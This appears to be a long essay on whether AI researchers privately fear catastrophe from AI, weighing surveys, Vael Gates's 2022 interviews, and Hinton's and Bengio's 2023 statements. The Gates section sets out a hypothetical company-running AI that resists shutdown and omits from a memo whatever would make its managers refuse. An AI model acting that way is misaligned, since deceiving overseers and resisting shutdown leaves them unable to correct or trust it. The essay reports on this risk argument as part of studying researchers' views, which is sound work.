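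Grace also compared researchers from different backgrounds. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher chances of catastrophe. Their lower response rate would make the published chances of catastrophe too low, whereas critics fear they are too high.

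Critics have also complained about who pays for the surveys. Scientific American pointed out AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to bias the results again. That is a fair answer to the charge that funders bought a result, but people who think extinction is the most important question about AI will tend to ask about it whether or not anyone pays them to.

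Critics have also pointed to respondents who regretted taking part. A few people's regret can't move a median based on well over a thousand answers, but some researchers stay away on principle. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they feared the results would be used to argue for slowing AI down, or would draw attention to distant risks at the expense of systemic problems.

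### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them write whatever they liked.

The team found researchers through an online archive that includes many papers not yet peer-reviewed. From 165,226 people with recent AI papers, they randomly chose 99,516 and emailed them in June 2024, offering no payment. The final sample was 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered the open question. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace gives 4% for the same survey, counting only those whose answers the team analysed. Non-response could therefore distort this survey at least as much as AI Impacts'.

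The team sorted the answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first, with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who were most worried about hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society as earlier technologies did. On this reading, a few powerful people with extreme hopes and fears have captured public debate, while the researchers closest to the work share everyone else's down-to-earth concerns. The rest of the survey gives this view some support. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks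 were greater.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), human disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and safety in general (1.6%). One answer filed under safety was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these categories to the 3.4% would give at most 12%, still far below half. The combined share could be lower because a single answer could belong to as many as three categories.

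The conclusion that researchers see AI as a normal technology is also stronger than the survey question supports. Nearly nine in ten researchers did not name malicious use either, but that doesn't mean they think criminals won't use AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had something modest in mind. Still, it is odd to say that researchers see AI as a normal technology when about half of them think AGI is inevitable.

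The survey is strong evidence against one version of the claim about hidden fear, that a large part of the field is deeply worried about extinction but afraid to say so. Respondents could write about that worry without having their names published, and very few did.

### How both results can be true

If a hundred researchers answered both surveys exactly as the two samples did, 51 would tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment is 10% or more, and three would mention existential risk when the UCL team asked what worries them most. Even if all three were among the 51, the other 48 would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe but name something else as their main worry.

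These results don't contradict each other. One of the 48 might think the catastrophe, if it comes, is a century away, while her parents are already being fooled by fake videos. Another might be almost certain that jobs will disappear, and worry more about that than about a remote possibility he can do nothing about. A third might write "misuse" and mean a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, which may be how she expects humanity to end. The UCL team would count her answer under misuse or malicious use.

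Critics accuse the AI Impacts survey of exaggerating the risk of extinction, but its respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order as in the UCL result. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts listed several things that might happen in the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Powerful AI with badly set goals ranked well below those, but almost half of respondents (46%) still thought it deserved that much concern.

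The answers from the 51 researchers support the claim that many people in AI, when asked, won't dismiss the possibility of catastrophe. They don't show that half the field expects one, since a person who says 10% thinks it probably won't happen, or that half the field is frightened, since AI Impacts asked for a probability, not a feeling. The answers from the three researchers support the claim that existential risk is seldom uppermost in researchers' minds. They don't measure how many others take it seriously, so reporting that "only 3% of AI researchers believe in existential risk" would misstate the question.

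Researchers are equally divided about what to do. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. Among the imagined hundred, at most 34 want a slowdown, so at least 17 of the 51 who see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe do not. They may think that faster progress would cure diseases, or that a slowdown would let someone less careful take the lead. A researcher like this who sounds cheerful about AI in an interview may be sincere.

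The UCL team describes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. A scientist in that group could talk about only the risks or only the benefits without lying, and which she talked about might depend on who was asking.

### How well researchers know the argument

Researchers can also agree that catastrophic risks deserve attention without having thought much about how a catastrophe would happen. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would do some of the same things, such as acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because those help with almost any goal. This idea is central to the case for taking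 catastrophic risks seriously.

Field also found that the experts who were least concerned tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning the argument makes people worry, or that people who find the subject silly don't read about it. The survey had only 111 participants, so its percentages may not represent the whole field. But the gap between 78% and 21% is wide, and it suggests that much of the concern is general support for safety rather than a specific fear that researchers have reached by reasoning and kept quiet about.

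The older evidence on safety research has the same ambiguity. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues reported that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. The figure had been 47% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and it was 72% in the 2024 round. The rise shows that safety has become a respectable interest. However, Zhang and colleagues defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher concerned only about chatbots inventing facts could truthfully answer "much more".

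The most recent figures come from a much weaker source, an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half nonetheless expected AI's long-term effect to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to a new survey, apparently the same one, wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, and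 presents this as evidence that unease has spread beyond campaigners. The poll can't establish a trend, because with 103 respondents its margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, and it came a few weeks after a burst of alarming news about AI.

### Anonymous worry and concealed worry

These surveys don't link anyone's anonymous answers to what that person says in public, so they can't show whether researchers are concealing their worries. Some of the researchers who gave AI Impacts an estimate of 10% may have said nothing publicly simply because they work on speech recognition and have never talked to a journalist.

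Grace's best reply to her critics also makes hidden fear look less common. She showed that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. Many of them probably came up with 5% while filling in the questionnaire, so they can't have spent years hiding that opinion. This partly solves Bensinger's puzzle, because an estimate that someone makes in thirty seconds and then forgets would not change how she talks in public, however frightening it looks once AI Impacts has combined it with a thousand others.

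The UCL results suggest another honest reason for staying quiet. A researcher who worries mainly about hype will hesitate to tell a reporter that AI might end humanity, even if she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, because she would expect the remark to add to the hype.

None of the published results from AI Impacts or the UCL team measures willingness to speak. AI Impacts' questions about extinction can't reveal pluralistic ignorance either, because they don't cover colleagues' views. A few more questions would be enough to find out whether respondents had ever stated their estimate in public, what stopped them if not, and how many of their peers they thought would agree. These questions would fit best in surveys of people who have employers to think about, such as Movchan's survey of AI workers, or in long conversations like the 97 confidential interviews a researcher held in 2022.

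The surveys also provide the weakest evidence about staff at frontier AI companies, where the claim about silence is strongest. AI Impacts' team thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers were privately afraid was about a few hundred people at a handful of companies, so a survey of thousands of academics could neither confirm nor refute it.

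## What 97 researchers said in confidential interviews in 2022

In 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that news about AGI spreads slowly through the field because researchers who change their minds about it don't usually tell their colleagues. If he is right, a department could be full of people who take the danger seriously and each think they are the only one.

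### Bensinger's explanation

Bensinger gave three reasons why researchers keep such a change of mind to themselves. AGI sounds weird, and they don't want to sound like weird outsiders. Their colleagues might hear the news as an attack on the field or an attempt to lower its status. And the possible responses, such as forecasting technology decades ahead or avoiding certain research because of its long-term effects, are foreign to how most scientists work. He thought that even scientists who find the argument intuitive often feel nervous and alone when they talk about it, because no institution supports them and their approach isn't widely seen as a respectable way to do science.

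In a Twitter argument about whether people who build AGI are knowingly and recklessly endangering the world, Michael Page doubted that they knew the risks. He thought nobody had laid out the case very clearly, and that anyone who claims a technology will kill everybody rightly faces a high burden of proof. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that a clearer case would help much. He thought it was very hard to convince people that their own jobs do harm, especially when their salaries depend on not understanding it.

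Bensinger disagreed with both. He said there were plenty of good introductions to the argument, although he granted that many researchers had never heard it in any detail. On salaries, he said researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to quitting, and many could easily find another job.

He also saw them as torn between wanting to sound important and wanting to sound serious. They can play AI up to make their work sound important (and because, in his view, it is), or play it down to sound serious. He thought nobody could speak accurately and concretely about the future of AI without sounding like a science-fiction enthusiast, and that researchers therefore keep looking for a third option that doesn't exist.

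Bensinger wrote that some researchers say nothing and turn their attention elsewhere, or steer the conversation into a dispute about whether "AGI" is the right label. Others mention only familiar goals such as curing cancer, without explaining how AI would do it or what else would change if it could. They put the large effects off to an unspecified "someday", or describe a change so gradual that nothing alarming ever happens. A researcher can also say that predicting the future isn't a scientist's job, or that even raising the subject is irresponsible. Bensinger noticed that people who call it irresponsible rarely argue that AGI is a century away, and that they treat that forecast as speculation too.

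An honest skeptic could say any of these things. She may object to "AGI" because she finds the concept muddled, or she may expect gradual change, as plenty of thoughtful people do. Bensinger was relying on his impressions of the field, and public remarks alone can't show who is being evasive. Confidential interviews are a better test, because researchers who give the same answers when nobody will learn their names probably aren't doing so to keep up appearances.

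His remedy was for people to say bluntly what they think about AGI, so that the subject stops seeming strange. He quoted a passage that credits Musk's remark about summoning the demon, rather than Hawking's careful warnings, with breaking the silence in 2014. According to the passage, Hawking's sober tone signalled that people had to watch their words on the subject. But if Selman was right that progress in machine perception drove the change, AGI would have come to seem less outlandish whatever Musk had said.

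### How Gates ran the interviews

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees were about 31 on average, and 38 were PhD students.

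Gates (2022), in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, explains that the invitation left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, and thought the low rate favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare and people who wanted the payment.

After some general questions, Gates asked each researcher to imagine an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Engineers would have to turn those wishes into mathematics the system can optimise, which they find hard to do with human values. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

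Gates next presented the argument behind instrumental convergence. The same AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It can't make a profit while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even without an instinct for survival. If it needs approval for a plan and its managers want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off or limiting them, and whether this is dangerous.

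Gates often argued back, and told the Stanford audience that there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". Some interviewees might have agreed just to be polite, so the interviews probably overstate how many researchers found the arguments convincing. But anyone with a hidden worry also had a good opportunity to admit it to a sympathetic listener.

### How many accepted the arguments

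Gates's team counted 55 of the 97 researchers as accepting the alignment argument, and the same number as accepting the instrumental one. These counts include anyone who called the argument valid at any point, even if they also rejected it. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, but only 40 of those who gave an opinion never called it valid. So at least 18 of the 55 called it both valid and invalid, and at most 37 accepted it throughout. By the same reasoning, at most 40 accepted the instrumental argument throughout.

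Researchers could also accept the alignment argument without dreading AGI. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist "completely" agreed with the argument and doubted that a society or even a single company could ever settle what such a system should aim for. But the researcher thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to cause society to collapse. They expected general AI to be at least 50 years away and hoped it would come sooner. Gates's count of people who accepted the argument includes this researcher, who had no dread of AGI to hide.

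Many of those who rejected the alignment argument thought that alignment would improve in the normal course of research, or that testing would catch failures before a system's release. Some said that people aren't aligned with each other either, and others said that alignment needn't be perfect. The most common replies to the instrumental argument were that designers wouldn't give a system such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about misuse. Eleven thought humanity faced greater dangers, a view that Gates linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine during the interview period.

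Gates partly sympathized with researchers who said nobody can predict how a system will fail until it is closer to existing. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s, knowing nothing about modern methods, could hardly have made much progress. A researcher who thinks AGI is still several breakthroughs away can therefore accept that it might be dangerous but see no point in discussing it yet.

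Several of these answers resemble the evasions on Bensinger's list. Of the 73 people who said at some point that AGI would arrive, 40% put it 50 to 200 years away and 18% put it more than 200 years away. Some who didn't want to work on alignment said it wasn't their problem. The researchers gave these answers in confidence, which suggests they meant them. Bensinger could reply that researchers want to believe in a slow, comfortable future as well as talk as if they do, but if they have persuaded themselves, they are no longer hiding what they think.

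The interviews give some support to what he says about the fear of seeming like an outsider. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, and those who accepted them tended to have stronger citation records. Gates's team made a great many comparisons, so this pattern may be partly due to chance. If the pattern is real, a researcher who stays quiet because she thinks only cranks worry about AGI is wrong about who would agree with her.

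Habryka's explanation has less support. If salaries stop people from understanding the argument, researchers in industry should resist it more than academics. In the interviews they did, but only slightly. The difference could easily be chance, because only 28 interviewees worked in industry at least part of the time. In AI Impacts' 2022 data, industry researchers were more worried than academics. Habryka's explanation may still apply to people whose job is to build AGI, but few industry researchers had that job in 2022.

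### Who would work on the problem

Fifty-five people gave Gates some answer about whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, though almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Three others already worked on the problem. Most weren't keen to change fields, because they had other interests and skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or felt too far from the forefront to contribute. Gates usually skipped the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the share of all 97 who were potentially interested was probably lower than 13 in 55.

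These answers are better explained by what researchers would lose by changing fields than by a lack of courage. An expert in computer vision who moved to alignment would give up years of skill for a field that, as several interviewees complained, did not yet have clear research questions.

At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take some new action at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

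The 51% is easy to overinterpret, because Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, and some interviewees may have said yes to please an interviewer they liked. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest, so the interview may have had more effect on people it didn't convince. But if half the researchers still thought differently months after a single conversation, they can't all have been keeping quiet about settled views. This fits Page's suspicion that the people who build AI had not met a clear case for the risks, even if, as Bensinger said, plenty were available.

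### Colleagues, money and standing

Gates did not routinely ask researchers whether they kept quiet about AGI or what they thought would happen if they spoke, so anything they said about it came up by chance. The website Gates launched for the interviews in February 2023 included anonymised transcripts from the 83 researchers who had agreed to share them. Ten of the 82 who answered the July email had not agreed to share even an anonymised transcript, so the published set may leave out some of the most guarded people.

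Interviewees did complain about incentives, but mainly about their effect on what researchers study. The computational neuroscientist blamed "the funding structure, and the incentive structure for the scientists" for the neglect of how neural networks work inside. Companies profit from small gains in performance, so most conference papers only show that a new method beats its competitors. Six interviewees said that the field pays too much attention to benchmarks or performance. Gates similarly said that few interviewees had considered the distant future because they had no incentive to.

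Gates's team listed the miscellaneous themes that at least three people raised, including arms races, blame and the concentration of power. Fear for one's reputation is not on the list. The team did not tag these themes systematically, so it could have missed a few such remarks, but it would probably have noticed if dozens of people had said they were afraid to talk.

Forty-one interviewees described how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change. Eighteen wanted them to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 said AI was overhyped. If the colleagues of those 18 privately cared just as much as they did, this would be pluralistic ignorance. But Gates didn't interview the colleagues, and "ethics or safety" covers much more than AGI.

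One interviewee was worried and had published little about it. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, said he feared a runaway process in which machines grew ever more powerful. He compared most people's prospects to those of monkeys, which have no say over their future now that slightly cleverer primates run the world. He guessed that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research, but he couldn't point to any concrete contribution.

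Duvenaud was a little ashamed of this, but he didn't attribute it to fear. He and his collaborators would identify a problem, demonstrate it in a toy example and then feel that the point was too obvious to publish. Nearly every time, someone else wrote the same paper and it proved valuable. He called his abandoned projects "invisible", since anyone counting published papers would have thought he had no interest in the subject.

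Duvenaud also had a reason to avoid publicity that Bensinger's explanation leaves out. He was afraid that AI safety would grow too fast. He expected the field to become high-status eventually, and thought that would be "the beginning of the end", because people who join a field for status let it drift towards pointless questions. He also thought it had more funding than anyone knew how to spend. Still, he would have liked a few more people to know about AI safety, because he suspected that its obscurity kept some away.

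Duvenaud, a professor who had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, fits Bensinger's account very well in one respect. As the interview ended, he said it had made him realise how uncertain he was about whether his views were mainstream even among people who work on AI safety. He had not had many long conversations about them. Gates replied that people in that community believed much the same. Another researcher Gates interviewed had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community of people doing the same, which resembles the loneliness Bensinger described.

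### Silence and unfamiliarity

Most interviewees, however, had no long-held fear to hide. They had thought little about what the world would be like in 50 years. Although 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of alignment before. About 25 people, a quarter of the sample, had both heard of alignment and accepted the argument, and a few of them already worked on it.

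Some of the 30 may have known the idea under another name, since six interviewees mentioned paperclips, the example Bostrom made famous. Even so, a large part of the group probably hadn't been suppressing the conclusion, since they reached it during a video call. A reader who replied to Bensinger described something similar at a big technology company, where people were so absorbed in everyday technical problems that they formed no ideas of their own about the further future. Some found it so hard to make machine learning do anything useful that they couldn't imagine a system improving itself.

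Unfamiliarity with alignment is a weaker explanation for any public silence among senior people and staff at the leading companies. The five recommended researchers, who were generally more senior, had thought about alignment an unusual amount, although Gates had picked them because their opinions on safety seemed useful. Interviewees from OpenAI and DeepMind had also heard of alignment.

Bensinger can reply that everyone else's unfamiliarity is exactly what his theory predicts. If the people who know about the argument don't mention it, their colleagues won't hear it. Suppose that each newly persuaded researcher explains the argument to m colleagues who haven't heard it, and that a share p of those colleagues accept it. Each persuaded researcher then persuades mp others on average, and the argument keeps spreading only if

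mp > 1.

Slightly more than half of Gates's interviewees who had not heard of alignment accepted the argument. At that rate, each person who accepted it would have to explain it to about two colleagues to keep it spreading. If embarrassment limited them to one colleague each, it would stop spreading, even though half of all listeners found it convincing. A short conversation would persuade fewer people than an hour with Gates, so in practice they would each have to tell more than two.

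But m can also be low because people are indifferent. A researcher may find the argument sound but believe it concerns the next century, and so never think to mention it. By 2025 AI risk had been in the news for years, yet most of Field's experts still hadn't heard of instrumental convergence. Their colleagues' silence can't fully explain this, because anyone who was curious could have read about it.

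Gates's July email contained three yes-or-no questions. A fourth, on whether the recipients had discussed the argument with any colleagues, would have tested Bensinger's theory directly, and the 42 researchers who reported a lasting effect were ideal people to ask. Any who hadn't discussed it could have said whether they were nervous or just not interested enough.

An experiment like Schroeder and Prentice's with student drinkers would better test why researchers stay silent. Some departments would hear only the argument about AGI risk, while others would also learn how many of their own members took it seriously in an anonymous poll. If researchers in both groups started discussing AGI, the main obstacle would have been that they didn't know the argument. If only those who had seen the poll results did, they had been holding back because they misjudged their colleagues' views.

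## Hinton, Bengio and the public statements of 2023

Most of the researchers Gates interviewed were too junior for outsiders to notice whether they talked about AGI. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In spring 2023 both men began to warn publicly that AI might escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Both explained why they hadn't done so sooner, and neither described hiding a fear for years.

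### What Hinton believed and when

Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s and wasn't bothered that its world-destroying AI was a neural network. He was pleased that the film portrayed the technology as promising, because most researchers then thought it mildly interesting at best. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that Hinton saw his work as part of a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. In 2013 he sold a three-person startup to Google and went to work there.

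Hinton was already pessimistic about AI by 2015, and said so to a reporter. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him talking with Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he replied that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

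Hinton made almost the same point in May 2023, when he told an interviewer that he knew of no case in which the less intelligent thing was in control, as The Decoder (2023) reported. His doubts about control had therefore been in print for eight years, during which he worked for Google. But his estimate of how soon the problem would arise had changed. He told The New York Times, as quoted by 9to5Google, that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Now he thought they were very close. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

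One cause of Hinton's unease was his own use of ChatGPT. He had written "Fox News is an oxy moron" in reply to an interview request, and asked the chatbot to explain the joke. Its first answer was that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the spelling suggested Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Rothman reports that Hinton was astonished and grew more uneasy the more he used the system.

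Hinton seems to have held back for a few months. In March 2023, while he still worked for Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable," he said. "That's all I'll say." On the day his departure became public, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. If those months included March, he was much more worried than his answer to CBS suggested. Even so, he had told a national broadcaster that human extinction was possible, so he does not seem to have been hiding the idea.

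### Why Hinton left Google

Metz (2023) broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May in the New York Times story *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Hinton objected the same day that the story implied he had left to criticise Google. He wrote in a tweet, reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

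In the tweet, Hinton denied having a grievance, but he didn't deny that his job had restrained him. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and told MIT Technology Review, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes this and adds that Hinton had good things to say about Google, and that he thought they would be more credible once he had left.

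Hinton described the ordinary tact of an employee who knows that anything he says about the industry will sound like a comment on his employer. He did not claim that Google had threatened him or ordered him to keep quiet. Such tact needs no enforcement, so it would not appear in a contract. Hinton also had less to lose by speaking than most employees, especially younger ones with careers to consider. He told Nikkei that he had talked to his boss about retiring because he was 75, as well as about his worry over the existential threat and his wish to speak publicly about it.

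### How Bengio changed his mind

A BBC headline said that Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, felt "lost" over his life's work, though he had never said so. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gave a fuller account of what he had been going through.

For most of a career that began in 1986, Bengio treated AI as pure science. As companies adopted it, he began to think about its effects on society and helped to produce the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was talking publicly about harm from AI well before 2023, but not about extinction.

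In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines that pursue badly specified goals. He understood the argument, but he "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring society large benefits long before it became dangerous, and thought it would be hard to design safety measures for AI that nobody had invented yet. He was glad some people studied safety, but he went back to his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

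Gates's interviewees gave many of the same answers in confidence in 2022. Bengio would presumably have given them too, since he has said he believed them.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4, released the following March, was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought it probably had much the same design, with more computing power and more or better data. For over two years he had been working on a method that he hoped would give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked. If scale had closed part of that gap and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could be near. He cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

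Bengio combined this with Hinton's argument from a talk at Cambridge. Two people in conversation exchange about 39 bits per second, whereas computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would therefore automatically surpass it. When Bengio read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make such a machine controllable.

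### Looking the other way

Bengio thinks the pressure shaped what he believed in private, so his silence does not fit well with Kuran's model, in which reputation makes a person's public statements differ from his private view. People want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they find reassuring arguments before they reach a conclusion they would need to hide. "It's very challenging psychologically," he told Time, to realise that work he had thought would be a great thing for society might be catastrophic. A guarantee that nobody would punish him for speaking would have made no difference in 2021, because he had no warning to give.

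His account is candid, but he is recalling his old opinion after changing his mind. Once he found Russell's argument convincing, he needed to explain why it hadn't convinced him in 2019, and wishful thinking is one explanation. A simpler one is that the evidence for near-term AGI was poor in 2019 and he responded sensibly when it improved. His essay supports both explanations, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

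It is easy to accuse anyone who remains calm of motivated reasoning. Bengio partly avoids this problem by applying the charge to both sides, himself included. He writes that people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the danger as science fiction are both overconfident. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, he said he had collected the arguments partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

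In the essay, Bengio also argues against the view that a careful scientist should keep quiet about a speculative danger. He cites a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but should also act to prevent disasters they can't rule out.

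The distinction is useful, but in the example the feared event turned out to be possible. Physicists could also test for a chain reaction in a laboratory. Bengio concedes that nobody can run a controlled experiment on machines cleverer than people, so caution like Fermi's could keep AI researchers quiet for much longer.

### The pause letter

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter warned of a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Bengio signed it, but Fortune (2023) noted that Hinton, who was still at Google, did not.

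The institute had approached hundreds of prominent researchers and executives weeks earlier. This spared them from having to go first, which is the obstacle in Granovetter's threshold model. But the specific demand for a pause made signing difficult, particularly for people whose employers would have had to stop work. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected the pause.

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people for about half an hour each and gave questionnaires to those who had less time. They wrote the paper for a course and it was not peer-reviewed, but the people they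 interviewed read and approved what it said about them.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both its request and its reasons were wrong.

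They signed the letter to get the attention of AI companies, regulators or the public. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on it to have an impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A critic of silence might hope it would do the same for individual researchers.

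Struckman and Kupiec write that a large majority of the 37 interviewees did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe, and that only a few shared its existential focus. They give no exact count. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons, and the concentration of power in a few companies. One exception was James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT. He was extremely worried about existential risk and argued that nobody should build a powerful AI with even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

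The study is small and covers only people who signed, and people at MIT were more likely than anyone else to be emailed. But it gives reason not to read the letter as a list of researchers who had finally admitted to fearing extinction. Critics of silence complain that researchers are more worried in private than in public, but several signers were less worried in private than the letter implied. Vardi signed a document more alarming than his own opinion because he valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

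### One sentence and no demand

David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, proposed a much shorter statement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May. It is a single 22-word sentence, which calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was an explicit attempt to break a silence. The organisers introduced its single sentence by remarking that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest dangers of advanced AI. The statement was meant to overcome that obstacle and open up discussion, and also to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the risks seriously. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A worried researcher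 can learn from an anonymous survey that some of her colleagues agree with her, but with a public list of names she can also see which ones, and they know that she can see it.

In *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Krueger said people used to mock him for worrying about existential risk. He thought some scientists hesitated to speak because they didn't want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". He argued that a system could get out of control without being self-aware.

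Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about what to do, could all sign. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees also signed. These employees could sign alongside a Turing Award winner and, in some cases, their own chief executive.

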